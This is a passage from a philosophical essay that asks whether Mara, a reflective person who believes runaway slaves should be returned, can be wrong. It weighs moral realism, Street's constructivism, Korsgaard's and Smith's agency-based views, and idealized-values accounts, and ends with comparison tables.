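In *Why idealize?* (2005), David Enoch raised a more basic objection to theories of this kind by asking why we should care what people would want in ideal conditions. The natural answer is that people judge better in good conditions. We weigh flour on good scales instead of rusty ones because the flour already has a weight, and good scales are more likely to show it. But if being desirable just is being what ideal agents would want, nothing is already desirable for ideal conditions to help people detect. Enoch argued that realists can give the natural answer but their opponents can't, so the opponents' choice of ideal conditions seems unmotivated.

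Smith has two possible replies, although *Rethinking the Moral Problem* doesn't address Enoch directly. The first comes from his 1994 work, where he thought he was spelling out what people ordinarily mean when they talk about reasons. If he was right, that explains why people ask what a fully rational person would want, but it doesn't show that they should. The second is his newer view that being an agent brings with it a standard for being a better or worse one. If so, the idealization isn't an arbitrary addition. The argument for this view resembles Kantian arguments and is best considered with them.

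People who tie value to desire can also say that information lets someone respond to the thing itself instead of a false picture of it. If Mara wants to drink from a well because she doesn't know it is poisoned, she really wants clean water. This seems a good reason to care about informed desires. It doesn't help with V1, though, because Mara already knows what happens to the people she returns and wants them returned anyway.

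### Wrong forever

A moral realist can hold that there is a moral truth even if people never agree on it. David Lewis made a similar point about philosophy in general in the introduction to his *Philosophical Papers* (1983). Two philosophers might bring their opinions into equilibrium as carefully as possible, and one might conclude that there are no gods and the other that there are many. Neither has necessarily made a mistake of method, but at least one of them is wrong about what exists. Similarly, somebody fired the first shot at Lexington, though the evidence may be gone and historians may never agree about who it was.

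Kelly and McGrath think the same can hold for morality. If moral facts don't depend on what anyone would conclude, Mara and the Quaker can disagree forever, with one of them wrong the whole time. McGrath also argues that realists need to accept only trivial claims about agreement. For example, if "fully informed" means knowing all the facts, including the moral ones, then fully informed people agree about V1. This follows from the definition, but it doesn't let us predict what Mara would think after another ten years.

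Smith accepts that this kind of realism is possible. He objects to it only on behalf of people who share his view that moral facts give everyone reasons to act, regardless of their desires. On this view, moral facts are supposed to let people get along by freely doing what they have reason to do, and a fact hidden even from ideal reasoners couldn't do that. This counts against realism only if moral facts have to play that role. A runaway slave might reasonably think that returning her is wrong even if the slave catchers can never find this out.

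*Normative realism* examines a different problem that permanent disagreement may cause for realists. If Mara and the Quaker would never agree about which acts are good, they may not mean the same thing by "good", like an American and an Englishman arguing about whether football players may use their hands. A philosopher who expects ideal agreement can say that two people are talking about the same thing if they would eventually agree about it, but a realist who gives up that expectation needs another explanation. One that seems fairly good is that Mara and the Quaker both use "good" to decide what to do, and they can't both get their way about the woman in the barn.

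Agreement would not show that the realist is right, either. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* points out that people's moral views could converge for reasons that have nothing to do with moral facts. If Mara's town conquered the far side of the river and took over its schools, nearly everyone might believe V1 within two generations.

Realism without agreement gives the verdict most readers want, that V1 is false despite all Mara's reflection. But a realist can't tell her how to discover this, since she has already used the methods available to her and still accepts V1. She and the Quaker each find their own view obvious, and each can explain the other's as the product of a bad upbringing. An externalist could say that the Quaker knows V1 is false because she reliably responds to what is wrong with it. That may be true, but Mara would need some of the same sensitivity to recognize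 it in the Quaker. Neither of them can have epistemic certainty, because a realist has to allow that a view can survive all reflection and still be false.

### An emperor who makes no mistake

Sharon Street, who used evolution to argue against realism, thinks that moral truth never gets this far away from people's own values. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, quotes her definition of constructivism about reasons. It amounts to this:

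- X is a reason for a person to do Y if and only if her judgment that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgments about reasons.
- Nothing further makes the judgment true.

In the original version of Mara's case, a constructivist can easily say that she might be wrong. If V1 can't survive its conflict with V2, she has been mistaken by her own standards, even if she never notices.

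Street follows her view to a conclusion that many philosophers would treat as a refutation of it. She considers an imaginary version of Caligula, the notoriously cruel Roman emperor, who values torturing people for fun and whose values are ideally coherent. He has all the facts, never regrets anything, and has no other values that count against torture. As Guardo explains, Street accepts that such a person is possible, and that he has conclusive reasons to torture people and makes no mistake in doing so.

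This Caligula is unlike most cruel people, who also want friends, dislike some of what they have done, or would hate to be treated the same way. Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays shows how hard it can be to imagine a coherent eccentric. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day, which seems plainly irrational. But *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports Street's observation that if his preferences change at midnight, his Tuesday self will regret what he arranged. Part of what seems irrational about him may come from this conflict between his earlier and later selves, which an ideally coherent eccentric wouldn't have.

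Street can also say that everyone else has excellent reasons to stop Caligula, and that his victims can lock him up even if he is not irrational. But on her view they can't truthfully tell him that he has a reason to stop. This may matter little in practice, because he wouldn't listen anyway, but people who condemn torturers usually think they are saying more than that they oppose them.

Mara is much less strange than Caligula. She loves her parents and feels shame, and an attachment to one runaway could leave her with a feeling that her values don't explain. Street expects people to have many reasons in common because they share a human nature, although she thinks this is contingent. So a constructivist can say that a real Mara would probably be wrong by her own standards, and would find this out if she looked harder. But if she has really reached the end of reflection in the hard version,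 V1 survives scrutiny in light of everything else she values, and on Street's view she has reason to return the woman in the barn.

This gives the elders an alarming amount of power. In the formal model, a single remark from them led Mara to give up V2 and keep V1. A realist would say that the elders misled her about the moral truth. If her values now all fit V1, it seems a constructivist like Street must say that the remark changed what is true for her. Street could reply that the elders gave Mara a bad reason to abandon V2, judged by the values she had at the time. But one of those values was V3, her principle that what the elders call good is good, and judged by V3 the reason was a good one.

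Guardo argues that two of Street's views conflict. Street has claimed that everyone, whatever they value, has conclusive reason to accept constructivism, because her evolutionary argument for it is sound from every standpoint. But she also thinks that reasons for belief depend on the believer's standpoint. Guardo imagines Shannon, who usually believes what her evidence makes very likely, except when believing it would make her severely depressed. If that is her standard, Street's argument may give her no reason to accept constructivism. Guardo doesn't think this matters much in practice, because actual realists accept ordinary standards of evidence. But it might matter for Mara. If her elders also taught her that testimony against them never counts, then on this view she could have no reason to believe the runaways even about the facts.

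Maclure (2020), in *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value*, defends a version of Street's view and adds that values must fit together to be justified. That requirement would rule out the values of a careless Mara, but the values of the Mara who has reflected for ten years already fit together.

### What being an agent might commit her to

Kantian constructivists agree with Street that moral truth comes from the standpoint of agents, but they think that standpoint contains much more than Street allows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, their view is distinctive because it explains moral truths through practical reason and its relation to agency. On Kant's own conception, nobody has privileged access to moral truth and everyone has equal standing in working out what to do, so V3 is wrong from the start because it gives the elders special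 standing.

Christine Korsgaard gave the best-known modern argument of this kind in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). In outline:

- A reflective agent doesn't simply act on her impulses. She can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives her a reason.
- She finds her reasons in her practical identities, which are descriptions under which she values herself, such as "daughter" or "citizen".
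- She needs these identities because she is human, meaning a creature who can't act without reasons. So if she takes any of her reasons seriously, she must value her own humanity.
- Reasons are public, in the sense that people can share them. So she must value the humanity of other people too.

If the argument works, Caligula is wrong about torture and Mara is wrong about V1, whatever else they value, because valuing anything commits them to valuing everyone.

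Mara's elders would also find it hard to avoid the argument by denying that slaves are agents. They can say that slaves are inferior, but slave states held slaves responsible for crimes. Frederick Douglass argued in 1852 that slaveholders, by passing such laws, had acknowledged that the slave was a responsible being. V1 similarly assumes that slaves are responsible for what they do. A town might have a rule for returning stray cattle, but it would make no sense to tell the cattle that leaving was a sin.

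The weakest step is probably the claim that reasons are public. Korsgaard says that someone who torments a stranger can't hear the stranger's protests as mere noise. That seems true, but Caligula may understand that his victim has a reason to want the torture to stop, and enjoy the torture partly because of this. Korsgaard has to show that the victim's reason is also a reason for Caligula, and critics doubt that she can do so by appealing to the publicity of language or thought.

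G. A. Cohen raised another difficulty by describing an idealized Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honor. The code is part of the man's practical identity, so it seems to give him obligations, including some terrible ones. Korsgaard accepted that his obligation is in a sense real, but thought that if he kept reflecting, he would see that he had to give up the role. Mara's identity as a loyal daughter of her town is much like his. She has kept reflecting and hasn't given it up, so Korsgaard must say that she stopped too soon or reasoned badly somewhere.

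Enoch's *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) raises an objection that would apply even if every step worked. If agents must value humanity, Mara could still ask why she should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", a creature very similar to an agent but without this commitment. Defenders answer that she can't opt out of being an agent, because asking for a reason is something an agent does. Enoch replied that being unable to leave a game of chess wouldn't by itself give someone a reason to try to win.

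Smith's newer theory also starts from agency. He calls this an argument "from below" because it doesn't assume any moral judgments, so it can't start from corrupted ones. Some kinds of thing come with a standard for judging them. A parasite lives off a host, and one parasite is better than another, as a parasite, if it does this more successfully. Similarly, agents form beliefs and act to satisfy their desires, and the best agents robustly do what they have reason to do, meaning they would also do it in a wide range of other circumstances.

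He then compares two pictures of an ideal agent. In the first, which he associates with David Hume, the agent's reasons come only from a tidied-up version of what she already wants. This agent is fragile because what she wants today may lead her to destroy her ability to get what she will want next year, and because other people may get in her way. The agent in the second picture is more secure because she wants all agents to have the ability to learn and to satisfy their desires, doesn't want to interfere with anyone's use of this ability, and lives among others who want the same things. Smith concludes that all ideal agents have these two desires, to help and not to interfere, because having them is part of being ideal, though their other desires can differ in any way.

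This gives him agreement, though much less than he wanted in 1994. It also counts directly against V1, because returning someone to slavery interferes with nearly everything she might want to do. The owner can't complain that the runaway interferes with his desires, because the protection doesn't cover desires he can satisfy only by interfering with someone else.

Smith's argument depends heavily on ideal agents living among other ideal agents. A slaveholder doesn't live among ideal agents, and domination may work quite well for him. Smith can answer that domination is fragile, since the slaveholder might have been weaker than his slaves. But the slaveholder could grant this and buy more guns. He could also accept that he is a less than ideal agent and ask why that should bother him, just as we can accept that a parasite is successful without having a reason to admire it. Smith leaves for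 another occasion the argument that his conception is the best one, and he describes the reasons it supports as extremely vague.

Unlike the others, these theories might in principle give Mara epistemic certainty, through a proof from the nature of agency. In practice, her confidence in the conclusion is limited by her confidence in each step. If she gives each of Korsgaard's four steps a credence of 0.8, assuming the earlier ones hold, her credence that all four hold is 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 0.41. That gives her more than enough doubt about V1 to keep quiet when the slave catchers come, but it is far from certainty.

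### Wiser and better informed

Many people who reject both realism and Kant would still say that Mara should follow the values she would have if she were wiser and better informed. On this view, she can be wrong about V1 now by a standard that is still in some sense hers. But there are many ways to make someone wiser, and they don't all lead to the same values.

Brandt proposed exposing a person repeatedly and vividly to the relevant facts, and keeping the desires that survived. Mara has the facts, but she might not have imagined them vividly enough. Imagining one flogging in full detail might lead her to give up V1, but imagining a thousand might make her numb, as people sometimes become when they work around suffering.

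Rawls used a very different device for questions of justice. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* explains, he asked which principles free and equal people would agree to behind a "veil of ignorance", where they didn't know who they were or what they deeply cared about. The veil improves people's judgment by taking information away. Suppose Mara is behind it and knows only that she will turn out to be a runaway or an owner. If being returned harms a runaway 50 times as much as losing the runaway harms an owner, the calculation that favored keeping quiet now favors rejecting V1, unless her chance of being the runaway is below about 2 percent. Rawls expected people behind the veil to be more cautious than this and to focus on the worst position they might end up in.

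So the veil corrects V1 easily, but it does so by making Mara give a runaway's interests the same weight as an owner's, and in the hard version she has never accepted that she should. Building impartiality into the idealization decides in advance the question that Mara and the Quaker disagree about. The elders could build in their own answer just as easily, for example by defining a wiser Mara as one who has studied scripture with them for forty years.

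| How Mara is idealized | What probably happens to V1 |
|---|---|
| She knows all the nonmoral facts | It survives, because she already knows them |
| She vividly imagines each runaway's life | She may give it up, or she may become numb |
| She doesn't know whether she is a runaway or an owner | She gives it up |
| She studies with the elders for forty years | It survives, with better arguments |

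Mara needs some way to choose among these. If she uses her present values, V3 will probably lead her to the elders' version. If she uses the values of an idealized self, she has to decide which idealized self to ask. In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that there is a privileged idealization to discover. People may have to choose one, or choose which changes to themselves they are willing to endorse. Realists have an easier time because they can prefer whichever idealization is most likely to lead to the truth, but to identify that idealization they need some idea of what the truth is.

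A slight idealization of Mara will still let her upbringing shape the result, but a stronger one creates another problem. If it gives her perfect knowledge, boundless sympathy and a hundred lives' worth of experience, the result may depend very little on her upbringing or on anything else about her. The Mara who comes home from the slave catchers could reasonably ask why she should take instructions from an idealized self who is a stranger to her. Being told that this stranger is a better person would help only if she already agreed about what is better.

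### Mara's position on each view

The table assumes that Mara has reflected fully in the hard version of her case and still holds V1. Felt certainty is possible for her on every view, so the last column covers only practical and epistemic certainty.

| View | Can she be wrong? | Can she find out? | Is certainty available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism without required agreement (Kelly and McGrath) | Yes, permanently | Perhaps not, since she could reflect perfectly and still miss the truth | Practical certainty if she has good independent evidence, but not epistemic certainty |
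| Truth requires rational agreement (Rawls's suggestion, Smith in 1994) | Yes, if rational agents would all reject V1. If they would disagree, V1 is neither objectively true nor something she can wrongly deny the opposite of | Only by learning what other rational agents would want, without a neutral way to identify them | Practical certainty at most, because nobody can check what all rational agents would want |
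| Street's constructivism | Only by her own standards, and V1 now meets them | Yes, by reflecting on her other values | Practical certainty about what her values support, but she could still misjudge her own values |
| Truth from agency (Korsgaard, Smith in 2024) | Yes, because being an agent commits her to respecting runaways | In principle, by reasoning about what an agent is | Epistemic certainty only if there is a proof she can't doubt, and the existing arguments are disputed |
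| Idealized values | It depends on the idealization | Only after she chooses one, and her upbringing may affect the choice | No more than she has about the choice of idealization |
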